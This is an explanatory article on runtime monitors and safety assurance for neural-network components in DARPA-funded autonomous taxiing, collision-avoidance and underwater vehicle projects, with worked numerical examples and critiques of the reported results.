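Two other teams used the same Boeing taxiing system to work on problems besides drift from the centerline, such as obstacles and failed cameras. One group at Berkeley calculated how a vehicle can stay safe after it loses sight of an obstacle. Another Berkeley group generated monitors that use the weather, time of day and runway surface to predict when the neural network will fail. SGT, a contractor at NASA's Ames Research Center, computed the probability that the aircraft was still within its lateral limits.

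### Staying safe without the camera

Most methods for avoiding obstacles assume that the vehicle will keep detecting them. *Eyes-Closed Safety Kernels* (Laine, Chiu and Tomlin, 2020) gives the example of a car approaching a cat. While the camera works, the car can drive through a spot that the cat could have reached, because the images show that the cat is elsewhere. If the camera fails halfway through the maneuver, the car cannot detect whether the spot is still clear.

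The eyes-closed safety kernel is the set of states from which the vehicle can avoid the obstacle even if it never sees it again. It is a stricter version of the recoverable states in the Simplex architecture. Engineers compute it before the vehicle operates:

1. From the obstacle's last known position, they calculate everywhere it could be at each later moment, given its top speed and turning rate. This region grows with time.
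2. They enlarge the region to allow for the sizes of the vehicle and the obstacle.
3. They work backward to find every vehicle state from which at least one maneuver stays outside the growing region.
4. They store a safety value and the best command for each state.

The safety value is

V = max over u, min over w, min over t, of d(t)

Here u is the vehicle's sequence of commands, w is the obstacle's sequence of moves, and d(t) measures how far the two are from colliding at time t, with a negative value meaning a collision. The vehicle must choose u without seeing the obstacle, and the calculation then uses the worst possible w for that choice. A state belongs to the kernel if V is zero or more.

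Suppose, with invented figures, that an aircraft is taxiing at 5 meters per second when its camera fails. A baggage cart that can move at 1 meter per second was last seen 40 meters ahead. The aircraft would reach that spot in 8 seconds, and by then the cart could have moved up to 8 meters in any direction. To pass the cart without the camera, the aircraft has to leave slightly more than 8 meters to one side of that spot, plus room for the wing and the cart. If the runway is too narrow for that, the aircraft can brake. At 1 meter per second squared, it stops after 12.5 meters, which is 27.5 meters from the cart's last known position.

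Stopping is only a temporary solution under the paper's definition of safety, which counts every collision as a failure, whoever causes it. A cart driving straight at the parked aircraft would reach it 27.5 seconds after the camera failed. This problem doesn't arise in Laine and colleagues' own example, a simulated car and a moving obstacle, because the car is faster than the obstacle and can keep driving away. The car escapes unless it starts out heading toward the obstacle and can't turn in time. Engineers would probably have to assume that nobody will ram a parked aircraft.

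During operation, the onboard computer only looks up V, which takes milliseconds. If the camera fails or V falls close to zero, the computer switches to the stored command. The condition on V restricts the vehicle even while the camera works, because some states that are safe with a working camera are unsafe without one.

The computation beforehand is much harder. It grows exponentially with the number of quantities that describe the vehicle and the obstacle, and solving the equations on a grid introduces small errors. The method also assumes that the vehicle's position is always known. In taxiing, that position may come from the camera too, so the aircraft would need another source, such as the GPS or inertial estimates in the Collins design, to escape.

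Something else also has to detect that the camera has failed. Laine and colleagues assume the failure is detected instantly, and they explicitly leave the detection problem to other researchers.

### The live exercise

DARPA reported in January 2020 that the Berkeley, Collins and SGT tools had run on Boeing's X-Plane simulation and on a small test aircraft. The tasks were to follow the centerline and detect and avoid obstacles on the runway. DARPA considered both tasks important for unmanned aircraft at airfields and on aircraft carriers.

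During the live exercise, the assurance software detected an obstacle while the aircraft was taxiing, and a safety method planned a route around it, which the aircraft followed. When the software detected that the camera feed was noisy or obscured, the aircraft stopped until it could safely resume. DARPA says that the tools also detected other anomalies that could have made the learned component behave incorrectly, and that the aircraft stayed safe.

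The announcement doesn't give the number of runs, and one successful run of each kind would be enough to justify everything DARPA wrote. It also omits the aircraft's speed, the distance at which the software detected the obstacle, whether the obstacle moved, and how often the software missed a problem or raised a false alarm. A detector sensitive enough to notice a slightly dirty lens might also stop the aircraft for raindrops or a low sun.

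The announcement also says the eyes-closed method allows a system to "detect an anomalous input", a step that Laine and colleagues left out. Some other component must have detected the anomalies. DARPA doesn't identify it, so the exercise is weak evidence for any particular detector. The exercise does show that a real aircraft could detect an anomaly and respond safely, at least under the conditions the teams chose.

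### Learning when the network fails

VerifAI, an open-source toolkit from Berkeley, provides one way to decide when to distrust the network. Fremont and colleagues had used it to find the failures caused by the aircraft's shadow. Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021), in *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, used it to build runtime monitors. They observed that engineers can easily state what the aircraft must do, but usually don't know all the conditions in which it will do so when it relies on the network. VerifAI learns those conditions from simulated runs.

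An engineer first describes the possible situations in Scenic, a language for defining probability distributions over scenes. The taxiing program picked a time between 6 a.m. and 6 p.m., made a third of the runs rainy, and allowed rain only with certain cloud types. VerifAI then drew samples and ran each one in X-Plane. VerifAI can spread its samples evenly or use earlier results to concentrate on conditions where failures seem likely.

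The aircraft had to get within 2.5 meters of the centerline in the first 10 seconds and stay there. To train a monitor that gives advance warning, the team labeled each moment of a run by what happened afterward. They skipped the next 5 time steps, to leave time for a response, and checked the 10 after that. If the aircraft met the requirement in at least 8 of those 10, they labeled the moment safe, so brief deviations didn't count as failures.

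The team then removed information that an aircraft couldn't observe reliably in operation. Torfah and colleagues suggest leaving out the camera images and the network's estimates, because the monitor is meant to check whether those can be trusted. Time of day and weather are better inputs.

Finally, an algorithm fitted a decision tree to the data from 500 simulations. A decision tree is a series of questions, such as whether it is after noon and whether the sky is clear, that ends in an alarm or no alarm. The team set the algorithm to accept more false alarms so that the tree would miss fewer cases in which the aircraft left the runway.

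The tree has to generalize from limited data. Even with coarse categories for time, cloud, rain, starting position and skid marks, Torfah and colleagues count 6,144 combinations. Leaving out the skid-mark category gives 3,072, and each run starts in one of them, so 500 runs cover fewer than one in six.

The first monitor used only the weather, the time of day and the aircraft's starting position. It raised alarms mainly on clear afternoons, when the aircraft's shadow caused the network to make errors, and raised far fewer when heavy cloud removed the shadow. But in many runs the aircraft still left the runway near the 1,000-foot markers, where black skid marks covered a long stretch of the centerline.

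The team therefore trained a second monitor with information about skid marks over the previous 10 time steps. After 10 steps on a marked stretch, the monitor switched control to a backup that steered the aircraft toward the center, then returned control to the network once the marks ended. The backup was a simple program imitating a human driver, so these runs don't show how quickly a real operator would have taken over. A real aircraft would also need a way to find the skid marks. A map would go out of date as tires left new rubber, and a camera-based detector might be as hard to verify as the network.

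Torfah and colleagues show example runs with smaller deviations when the monitors were on, but they report no rates of missed failures or false alarms, both of which they could have measured in the simulator. False alarms matter especially for this design because the monitor checks conditions rather than the aircraft's position. It may take control from the network on a clear afternoon even if the aircraft is following the centerline.

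The monitor also depends on the network it was learned from. Fremont and colleagues found that retraining on afternoon images removed the shadow problem, but a monitor learned from the old network would still raise alarms every clear afternoon, so engineers would have to generate a new monitor after each retraining. A Simplex monitor that checks only the vehicle's state doesn't have this problem. One advantage of the decision tree over the neural network is that a person can read it and object to a rule that makes no sense.

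Engineers can also write the rules by hand and use simulation to set their limits. *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (He, Schumann and Yu, 2022) describes a NASA and Boeing monitor for a similar taxiing network. One of its rules raises an alarm if a heading error above 10 degrees persists for about 10 seconds, so it ignores brief errors that the steering will correct. The limit on distance from the centerline strongly affected the simulation results. Almost no runs succeeded with a limit of 30 feet, about half did with 40 feet, and all did with 50 feet.

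### Computing the probability of a violation

SGT's monitor estimates how likely the aircraft is to be more than 2 meters from the centerline. Asaadi and colleagues divide the width of the runway into nine bands, seven of them within the 2-meter limit, and the monitor continually updates the probability that the aircraft is in each band.

The update starts from the aircraft's previous position and the network's previous estimates of position and heading. These estimates matter even when they are wrong, because the controller uses them to steer. SGT's model has learned from simulated runs how likely the aircraft is to move from each band to the others. It then factors in the new camera image, using 280 decision trees trained to infer the true position. If a separate detector flags the image as unlike the training data, the model gives the image less weight.

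In an invented example, the model gives a 10% probability that the aircraft is outside the limit before a new image arrives. An aircraft outside the limit is six times as likely to produce that image as one inside it. The odds change from 1:9 to 6:9, so the probability that the aircraft is outside the limit rises to 40%. If it were only three times as likely to produce the image, the probability would rise to 25%.

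SGT and its industrial partner set the threshold at 30% to balance the risk of leaving the runway against stopping too often. At or above 30%, the system no longer accepts the claim that the aircraft is within its limits. The model also forecasts the aircraft's position up to 2 seconds ahead, about the time it would take to leave the runway after crossing the 2-meter limit. A contingency system turns the results into commands to continue, slow down or stop.

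Unlike the VerifAI study, this one reports error rates, all from simulation. The first three rows of the table are for a network trained on afternoon images, and the last two are for one trained on different conditions. A detection means correctly classifying an aircraft outside the limit, and a false alarm means misclassifying one inside it.

| Test conditions | Network: detected | Network: false alarms | SGT model: detected | SGT model: false alarms |
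|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, 7:30 a.m. | 95% | 15% | 100% | 0% |
| Clear, 10:15 a.m. | 87% | 17% | 100% | 0% |
| Overcast, 7:30 a.m. | 85% | 13% | 100% | 0% |
| Overcast, 12:15 p.m. | 1% | 0% | 99% | 20% |
| Clear, 11:45 a.m. | 20% | 0% | 80% | 2% |

The overcast case at 12:15 p.m. shows why a separate estimate is useful. The network's own output revealed only 1% of the violations, while SGT's model detected 99%. But the model also wrongly flagged 20% of the images taken within the limit as violations. At about three images a second, these false alarms would probably interrupt most taxi runs unless they were concentrated in a few places. At 11:45 a.m. the model raised few false alarms but missed a fifth of the violations. Asaadi and colleagues call themselves "cautiously optimistic" and say the validation was not exhaustive.

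The 30% threshold may also let the aircraft continue when the model cannot locate it. According to Asaadi and colleagues, the model spreads its probability evenly over the possible positions when its inputs differ from the data used to build it. If that means evenly over the nine bands, two of which lie outside the limit, the probability of a violation would be only 22%, even though those two bands cover 26 meters of a 30-meter-wide runway. SGT also computed the probability for a tighter limit of 1.43 meters, for which an even spread gives 44%, and this may have prevented the problem in practice.

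### A dynamic assurance case for taxiing

The computed probability is also evidence in a dynamic assurance case. *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023) uses taxiing as its example and distinguishes updates during a mission from updates between missions.

During a taxi run, software checks the evidence for each claim and colors the claim green, orange or red. The claim that the aircraft will stay near the centerline might depend on claims that the camera images resemble the training data, that the probability of a violation is below 30%, and that the brakes respond. If dirt on the lens makes the images unfamiliar, the claim about the images turns red. Under the stricter of two rules in the slides, a claim turns red if any claim supporting it is red. A more permissive rule would not turn it red while other supporting claims remained green. In the Boeing system, SGT displayed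 the computed probability to the safety crew observing the aircraft.

The argument itself should stay fixed during the run. Asaadi and colleagues reason that it is meant to convince people, who need time to review changes, so it makes more sense to revise it between missions.

For those revisions, the SGT team uses a diagram that links the causes of an accident to the barriers meant to prevent it. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) includes one for an aircraft taxiing at 25 knots on a wet runway at dusk. A steering malfunction or hidden runway markings could take the aircraft too far from the centerline. The barriers against this are runtime monitoring, redundancy and backups for the controller and the camera system. If they fail, emergency braking is the last barrier before the aircraft leaves the runway.

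Engineers can use the diagram to calculate how a small problem affects the overall risk. Suppose that testing before deployment produced 10 violations of the lateral limit in 1,000 runs (1%), and that emergency braking fails once in every 10,000 times it is needed. If the violations and braking failures are independent, the aircraft leaves the runway in one taxi run per million. Denney and Pai also give this rate as an example of a maximum acceptable one.

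In the next 200 runs, the engineers expect two violations. Under the rule in the slides, they keep their estimate if they see two or fewer. If they see five, the new rate is 15 in 1,200, or 1.25%, and the risk of leaving the runway rises to 1.25 per million, which is over the limit. According to the slides, the design is then likely unsafe, and engineers should reassess the risk and either add new safeguards or redesign the system. If the braking system had failed only one time in 20,000, the same five violations would have raised the risk from 0.5 to 0.625 per million, and the engineers could have improved a barrier or accepted the increase.

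Waiting for runway departures instead would be impractical, because an aircraft making 10 taxi runs a day would need about 274 years to complete a million. Counting violations gives information much earlier, but the multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. A wet runway, for example, can hide the centerline and also reduce braking. Denney and colleagues say their model still needs to be extended to cover dependencies between barriers.

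Denney and Pai are particularly concerned about practical drift, in which operators gradually loosen safety limits because nothing bad has happened. An airport might delay the switch to a backup so that aircraft clear the runway faster. Hundreds of uneventful runs could make the change look harmless even though the risk has increased. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) still describes traditional practice as often separating design-time and runtime evidence, which makes such a change harder to trace back to the original safety argument.

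### From the simulator to a real runway

The update rule counts a simulated run and a real run equally. Suppose engineers start with 1,000 violations in 100,000 simulated runs, and the real aircraft then has 20 violations in 200 runs. The real rate is 10%, ten times the predicted 1%, but pooling the data raises the estimate only to 1.02%. The rule would flag that 20 violations is more than the expected two, but the revised risk estimate would be almost meaningless. Engineers need to give the real runs much more weight or analyze them separately.

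VerifAI's monitors have a related limitation because they learn from simulated data. Torfah and colleagues describe the usual guarantee for this kind of learning as statistical, meaning that with enough simulated data, the monitor will probably be correct in most situations it encounters. That holds only if the real situations resemble the simulated ones. Aircraft shadows, which caused the afternoon failures, would probably cause failures on a real runway too, but the hours would vary with the season, the latitude and the direction of the runway. The training data would also lack any problem that the simulator doesn't reproduce, such as a certain kind of glare.

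Physical trials can test whether a monitor transfers, but engineers would need many of them. If a monitor detected all of 300 independent dangerous situations, they could be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 1% of such situations. Neema's illustrative target for the program's last phase allowed at most 100 physical trials. Even if the monitor detected the danger in all 100, engineers could only be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 3%. According to Warwick, Boeing has demonstrated automated taxiing on a real Cessna Caravan at NASA Ames, so a suitable aircraft exists for these trials.

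Laine and colleagues guarantee safety only for detected camera failures, and only while the vehicle matches their model. Asaadi and colleagues had trouble getting enough useful data and say the data's quality affects whether their model represents the aircraft across its intended uses.

Torfah and colleagues consider a completely correct monitor unrealistic. They want one that favors false alarms over missed failures, without raising so many that operators ignore it, and that people can trust more than the system it checks. To build that trust, they propose inspecting the monitor's rules and using VerifAI to search for cases in which the aircraft fails even with the monitor on. That search also takes place in simulation, and installing the monitor on a real system was beyond the scope of their tool. They know of no existing method that fully meets their criteria.

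## Collision avoidance: a monitored neural network in flight

Boeing's later challenge problem involved flight rather than taxiing. An unmanned aircraft has to keep a safe distance from another aircraft, called the intruder, and then return to its route. Boeing trained a neural network to plan the detour, and Collins, whose team had built the taxiing monitor, supplied a new monitor to decide whether the aircraft should fly it. Boeing's network takes in eight numbers instead of a camera image, so it is much easier to analyze. But an aircraft in flight can't stop, so the backup has to be another route around the intruder.

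### How the network plans a route

Osipychev, Margineantu and Chowdhary describe the planner in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction* (2023). They trained the network by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in a simulation and adjusts itself to earn more reward. They rewarded the network when the aircraft returned to its original route and penalized it when the aircraft came too close to the intruder.

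The simulation was a flat area of 20 by 20 kilometers. Each run placed both aircraft on a circle and pointed them at its center so that their paths would cross. The intruder didn't react to the other aircraft. Training lasted 100 million steps, or about a million encounters and three years of simulated flying. The real aircraft, a Cessna 208 Caravan, can turn at up to 5 degrees per second, but Boeing limited the simulated one to 3 so that the Caravan could fly any route the network planned.

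The eight inputs are the speed and heading of each aircraft, and the distance and direction to the intruder and to the goal. The network turns these into a command, but connecting its output directly to the aircraft's controls was unreliable and caused oscillations. The planner therefore runs the network inside the simulation. At each step, the network issues a command and the simulation moves both aircraft forward by one second. The planner records a waypoint every 20 steps. It generates 19 of these and takes a last one from the original route, which gives a plan covering 400 seconds. The calculation takes less than 60 milliseconds, and the aircraft's existing controller then flies the waypoints.

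Planning a whole route makes the network easier to monitor, because software can check the route before the aircraft flies any of it. But the check needs a forecast of the intruder's path over several minutes.

In more than 10,000 random simulated encounters, the planner avoided the intruder and returned to the route 98% of the time. In most of the failures, the aircraft started so close to the intruder that a conflict was probably inevitable. Osipychev and colleagues consider that failure rate too high for the planner to work alone and call for adding a monitor. That is sensible, but a monitor probably couldn't have prevented most of those failures, because the backup planner would have had no safe route either. A monitor helps only when the network's route is bad and the backup's is good, and the 98% figure doesn't measure how often that happens.

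### From position report to chosen plan

A diagram in Cofer's 2023 slides shows how the demonstration system fits together:

1. The intruder broadcasts its position over ADS-B, a radio system that aircraft use to report where they are and how fast they are moving.
2. Detect-and-avoid software uses this report and the test aircraft's own position to raise an alert when the two are likely to get too close.
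3. The neural network and a backup planner each propose an avoidance plan.
4. The monitor predicts the path that the test aircraft would fly under each plan, and separately predicts the intruder's path.
5. An assessment compares these paths to determine whether each plan keeps the aircraft far enough apart.
6. The plan selector picks one of the two plans, and a switch built by the Kestrel Institute passes it to the software that directs the flight.

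The slides don't give the selector's exact rule. Presumably it uses the network's plan whenever that plan keeps enough distance, and the backup plan otherwise. Osipychev and colleagues also describe using an outside monitor to track how far the aircraft has strayed from the predicted route. If the error grows too large, the monitor can request a new plan or switch to a backup mode.

### What flew and what ran in simulation

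Boeing held the live demonstration in 2021 at Grant County International Airport near Moses Lake, Washington. The demonstration platform was a full-size Caravan, and a second real aircraft acted as the intruder. A network trained entirely in simulation planned routes for a real aircraft, a considerable step beyond the simulated taxiing tests.

It is harder to tell how well the monitor performed. Cofer lists four cases: ordinary encounters from various directions, an intentionally defective network, a moving weather cell, and a new plan made partway through to extend the period the assessment covers. The slides don't identify which cases were flown and which were simulated. They don't give the number of encounters, the closest distance between the aircraft, or how often the monitor selected the backup plan. Osipychev and colleagues left the flight data to a separate paper, and the success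 rate they report comes from simulating the planner without the monitor.

The defective network tests whether the selector can reject a bad plan. The ordinary encounters could show whether it also accepts good plans, which the taxiing tests did not determine.

The network has no weather input, at least in the version Osipychev and colleagues describe, so it could plan a route straight through a storm. A monitor that includes the storm in its separation check can reject this route, provided the backup planner also accounts for the storm. Engineers could add a safety rule this way without retraining the network. The storm was almost certainly virtual, even if the test used a real aircraft.

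In the abstract of a 2022 talk, *Machine Learning and the Unknown Unknowns*, Cofer says that the flight demonstration used runtime assurance to "guarantee" the absence of unintended behavior. That is too strong if it refers to the network, which may still behave in unintended ways, as Cofer acknowledged in slides from 2020.

### Searching the network for bad decisions

Cofer, Osipychev and a third coauthor looked for those surprises with Marabou, a tool for verifying neural networks. An engineer specifies a range of inputs and an unwanted output, and Marabou either finds an input in that range that produces the output or proves that none exists. Marabou covers every input in the range, whereas a simulation tests only the encounters that someone runs.

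The team analyzed a small version of the planner's network, with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, that controlled only the direction of flight. The team describes this network as flight-tested, but the network in Boeing's paper has 256 neurons in each layer, so the findings may not apply exactly to both.

The aircraft had to stay at least 2,000 meters from the intruder. Proving that it always would is impractical, because the answer depends on a long series of decisions by the network and movements by both aircraft. The team instead asked what the network does when the two are exactly 2,000 meters apart. If both fly at speed v, the distance d between them changes at the rate

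ḋ = v[cos(β − ψ) − cos(β − ω)]

Here β is the direction of the intruder, measured clockwise from the test aircraft's nose, ψ is the intruder's heading relative to the test aircraft, and ω is the angle the test aircraft turns in the next second. Positive ψ and ω mean "to the right". For an intruder on the right, the distance shrinks whenever ω is greater than ψ.

Suppose both aircraft fly at 60 meters per second and the intruder is directly to the right, on a heading 1 degree to the left of the test aircraft's. If the network keeps the test aircraft on its current heading, the gap shrinks by about 1 meter per second. Turning 2 degrees to the left makes the gap grow at about the same rate.

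The network can turn the aircraft by at most 3 degrees in a second. Whatever the network does, the gap will shrink if the intruder's heading is more than 3 degrees to the left and grow if it is more than 3 degrees to the right. The team therefore searched only the headings in between, where the network's decision determines whether the gap shrinks. It tried intruder directions from straight ahead to straight behind, and for each one Marabou found an input on which the network let the gap shrink. Cofer summarizes the problem as a failure to turn away from an incoming intruder at the minimum distance.

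These errors break the separation rule, but they don't mean a collision is imminent. The courses are nearly parallel, so at 60 meters per second the gap can't shrink faster than about 6 meters per second. At that rate, the aircraft would take more than five minutes to meet, and the network might correct itself long before then. The analysis also doesn't show that an ordinary encounter would lead to these situations. The team thinks the training simulation rarely produced them, which would explain why the network handles them badly.

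Using Marabou, the team also found that small changes in the inputs could reverse the network's decision. In one of the five sample situations they tested, changing the inputs by 0.02 on their normalized scale, or about 3.6 degrees for an angle, switched the command from a strong left turn to a right turn. The team warns that this could make the aircraft swing back and forth. In a system that replans, sensor noise might also cause one plan to take the aircraft left of the intruder and the next to take it right.

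Finally, the team specified sensible behavior for the aircraft in six typical encounters. For example, it should turn if an intruder is approaching head-on and make no strong turns if the intruder is far away. The network violated the expectation in five of the six. A single bad input is enough to fail an encounter, so this isn't a failure rate. The exception was apparently the encounter with an intruder flying alongside in the same direction. According to Cofer, the aircraft always turned away from such an intruder when it was closer than 2,750 meters.

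### What the analysis means for the monitor

The Marabou results are a good argument for a monitor because the analysis found errors in a network that had already done well in simulation and had flown. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) notes that simulations can't guarantee correct behavior because they cover only a finite number of encounters. Given the errors it found, the formal analysis couldn't supply that guarantee here either. The team suggests adding the bad inputs to the training data, but engineers would then have to repeat the analysis on the new network. The newer version of the standard that Collins followed (ASTM, 2021) presents runtime assurance as an alternative to design-time assurance for functions like this.

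However, one flawed decision doesn't always make a whole flight unsafe. *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance* (2020) examined networks that imitate ACAS X, a family of systems that look up avoidance maneuvers in a large table. Small input changes sometimes altered the networks' advice, but an analysis of the networks together with the aircraft's motion found that the networks still avoided collisions. The Marabou study of Boeing's planner didn't include such an analysis, so it doesn't show how often the monitor would be needed.

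### Predicting where the intruder will go

The monitor can approve a dangerous plan if its forecast of the intruder's path is wrong. Osipychev and colleagues assume that the intruder keeps its course and speed and that the planner knows its state perfectly. Cofer's diagram includes a separate component that predicts the intruder's path, but the slides don't show how it works. The simplest method would be to extend the current course in a straight line.

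A small turn can make such a forecast badly wrong. If an intruder flying at 60 meters per second changes course by 5 degrees, it will be about 310 meters from its predicted position after one minute, 630 meters after two, and 2,100 meters after 400 seconds. A plan to pass 2,500 meters from the predicted position after two minutes might therefore bring the aircraft within 1,870 meters of the intruder. The error could exceed the safety distance by the end of the planner's 400 seconds.

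If the monitor instead assumed the worst, as the eyes-closed method for taxiing does, it would reject many safe plans. An intruder that can turn at 3 degrees per second could be more than 4 kilometers from its predicted position after one minute, so the aircraft would have to stay more than 6 kilometers from that position to be certain of keeping 2 kilometers away from the intruder.

Formal proofs have this problem too. Julian and Kochenderfer could guarantee the safety of collision avoidance networks only within assumed limits on how the aircraft maneuver, and relaxing those limits can lead to unsafe encounters.

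A more practical solution is to recheck the plan as new position reports arrive, so that the monitor relies on each forecast only briefly. This works as long as a safe backup plan still exists when the forecast changes. Suppose two aircraft approach head-on at 60 meters per second each, and the test aircraft can turn at 3 degrees per second. To stay 2,000 meters away from an intruder that holds its course, the test aircraft has to start turning when they are about 4.6 kilometers apart. If they start 10 kilometers apart, it has to turn after 45 seconds. If the monitor detects the danger later than that, it can still switch to the backup planner, but no turn will keep the aircraft 2,000 meters apart.

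The Simplex test addresses this by checking whether the backup would still work from the next state. Checking only that the network's plan looks safe from start to finish doesn't show that the aircraft could escape if the intruder turned halfway through. Cofer's diagram shows an assessment of both plans, but not whether the monitor also checks that the aircraft could escape later in the flight.

### How safe is the backup plan?

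The backup planner uses different software from the network, so it shouldn't fail for the same reasons. Osipychev and colleagues value this kind of diversity in critical components. But the alert, the monitor's forecast and both planners all use the position that the intruder broadcasts. If that position is wrong by a kilometer, the monitor could accept bad plans from both planners. The taxiing monitor, by contrast, had three ways to estimate position, although they shared some weaknesses.

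An aircraft that does not broadcast its position would not trigger an alert. This is a serious limitation for military use, because a hostile aircraft has good reason not to broadcast. The test aircraft would need radar or another sensor to detect it, and the monitor would have to account for that sensor's errors.

The assessment may also find that both plans come too close. On the ground, Collins could command HALT, but here the selector can only choose between the two plans. Picking the one with the greater separation would make sense, but the aircraft would still violate its safety rule.

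Needing a backup planner also weakens one reason for using the network. Osipychev and colleagues recommend their network for small, fast unmanned aircraft that can't carry a computer powerful enough to plan a route during flight. But if the aircraft must also run a conventional planner, the network saves little computing unless the backup is much simpler. Cofer says that machine learning isn't necessary in a version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft, because alternatives exist, and that engineers use it there to save memory or computing time.

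Later flight tests have used ACAS X itself. *Detect and Avoid and Collision Avoidance Flight Test Results with ACAS Xr* (Rorie and Smith, 2024) reports a test with two crewed rotorcraft that NASA completed in October 2023 with DARPA and the helicopter manufacturer Sikorsky. *Reliable Robotics completes FAA contract for detect-and-avoid data collection flights* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2026) describes tests of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft, with remote pilots and simulated traffic. Collins was one of the companies working on the prototype equipment.

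## Underwater vehicle: detecting inputs unlike the training data

Boeing's monitors could use GPS and the positions that other aircraft broadcast. A vehicle near the seafloor has neither, because radio signals fade within a short distance in seawater. It depends mostly on sonar, and if a neural network interprets the sonar images, the vehicle may carry no other instrument to check the result. Vanderbilt University's team therefore built monitors that examine the network's input. The monitors measure how much new images differ from the training data and raise an alarm when the difference is too large and lasts too long to be chance.

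### Following a pipeline without a map

Northrop Grumman supplied the underwater vehicle and its challenge problem. According to DARPA, the vehicle had to inspect seafloor infrastructure without having seen a map or layout of the area. *Assurance-based Learning-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, a set of Vanderbilt slides by Karsai, Koutsoukos and colleagues, shows the infrastructure as a pipe and the software as two neural networks. One extracts information about the pipe from side-looking sonar images. The other uses this and information about obstacles to choose a speed and heading.

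DARPA said the learned components significantly reduced the time and energy needed for the test mission and combined into one mission what would typically take several. It gave no figures, and the claim is about the learned components, not the monitors. Neema added that underwater missions are slow and communication is difficult, so a human operator may not be able to respond to a monitor's alarms.

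The University of Pennsylvania developed other monitors for the same vehicle. The university's *Verifiably Robust Sonar Perception* describes a network that finds the pipe in sonar images so that software can estimate its distance.

Most of the detail Vanderbilt has published concerns a stand-in, the BlueROV2, a small commercial robot with six thrusters that a person normally steers through a cable. Vanderbilt's *BlueROV2 Autonomy* describes software that simulates an autonomous version and can also run on the real robot. In *Fault-Adaptive Autonomy in Systems with Learning-Enabled Components*, Stojcsics, Boursinos and colleagues (2021) ran all their missions in simulation and left the real robot for further research. They note that vehicles built for long missions have one main thruster and steer with fins, so results about thruster faults on the BlueROV2 don't carry over directly.

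### Measuring how strange an image is

Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, explain how the Vanderbilt monitor works. It starts with a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image into a shorter list of numbers and then rebuilds the image from that list. Engineers train it on the same images as the network it monitors. It becomes good at rebuilding images of that kind and usually makes larger errors on unfamiliar ones. The monitor uses the error as a score for how strange the image is:

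α = ‖z − z′‖²

Here z is the original image and z′ is the rebuilt one. The formula squares the difference at each pixel and adds up the results.

A score of 20 means nothing by itself, so the monitor uses conformal prediction to put it on a common scale. Before deployment, engineers collect a calibration set, which consists of images from the same conditions as the training data that the autoencoder has not trained on. They compute and store a score for each. During operation, the monitor gives each new image a p-value:

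p = (number of calibration scores at least as high as α) / (number of calibration images)

A p-value of 0.03 means that 3% of the calibration images were at least as strange as the new one. If the new image comes from the same conditions as the calibration set, its p-value will be below 0.01 about 1% of the time. This holds for any autoencoder. A bad one makes the monitor miss strange images, but it doesn't make false alarms more frequent.

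Even so, a monitor that raised an alarm whenever p fell below 0.01 would be useless on a vehicle, because at 20 images a second it would raise a false alarm about every 5 seconds. The monitor needs to combine many p-values before raising an alarm.

### Adding up the evidence

Cai and Koutsoukos combine the p-values with a martingale, a quantity that behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. The gambler starts with 1 unit and bets that the images are unlike the training data. Each p-value multiplies the money by εp^(ε−1), where ε is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how the gambler bets. With ε = 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the money by 5, a p-value of 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and a p-value of 0.81 cuts it to 56%. For images like the training data, the multiplier averages exactly 1, so the gambler can't expect to profit. A long series of small p-values makes the money grow very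 quickly.

To avoid having to choose ε, the monitor averages over all its values:

M = ∫₀¹ ∏ₖ εpₖ^(ε−1) dε

If the p-values are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1, the chance that M reaches 100 is at most 1%.

To get several p-values from one image, the autoencoder rebuilds it N times with small random variations. The monitor computes M for the image and then keeps a running total over successive images:

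Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + log Mₜ₋₁ − δ)

The detector raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold τ. Subtracting δ at each step keeps S near zero while the images are ordinary. The published algorithm adds M, but the experiments used its logarithm because M becomes extremely large.

Cai and Koutsoukos also tested a faster detector called deep support vector data description (SVDD). Its network learns to map the training images close to a single point, and a new image's score is its squared distance from that point. This gives only one p-value per image, so the detector computes M over the last N images and raises an alarm when log M exceeds a threshold.

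This example of the autoencoder method uses invented numbers. Ten calibration images of a pipe have the scores 11, 13, 14, 16, 17, 19, 20, 22, 25 and 31. The vehicle then records an ordinary image and, later, an image in which a cloud of sand hides part of the pipe. The autoencoder rebuilds each image five times.

| | Ordinary image | Sand cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 15, 16, 18, 19, 21 | 26, 27, 28, 29, 30 |
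| p-values | 0.7, 0.7, 0.5, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 |
| M | 0.30 | 5.0 |
| log M | −1.2 | 1.6 |

Suppose δ is 1 and τ is 2. Ordinary images keep the total at zero, and each sand-cloud image adds about 0.6. Three sand-cloud images in a row bring the total to 1.8, and a fourth brings it to 2.4, which triggers the alarm. If the fourth image is ordinary instead, the total drops back to zero.

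Ten calibration images are too few for real use. If an image scored 35, higher than all ten, its p-value would be 0 and M would be infinite, so the monitor would raise an alarm immediately. A common correction counts the new image as part of the calibration set, which makes the lowest possible p-value 1/11. But then images scoring 35 and 3,500 get the same p-value, and neither looks much stranger than the sand cloud. A larger calibration set lets the monitor distinguish rare images from extremely rare ones.

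### Tests in a driving simulator

Cai and Koutsoukos tested both detectors on a simulated car, not on an underwater vehicle. The car approached a stopped vehicle at 90 to 100 kilometers per hour from about 100 meters away. One neural network estimated the distance from camera images, and another controlled the brakes. The training images included rain of up to 20 on the simulator's scale of 0 to 100. On test images from the same conditions, the distance estimate was wrong by 0.56 meters on average. In one run with heavier rain, which changed only the images and not the car's grip on the road, the error grew to almost 11 meters and the car hit the stopped vehicle.

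The calibration set had 2,040 images. In 108 of the 200 test runs the rain stayed within the training range, and in the other 92 it rose above 20. Cai and Koutsoukos tried two settings for each detector and each value of N, so the table gives ranges.

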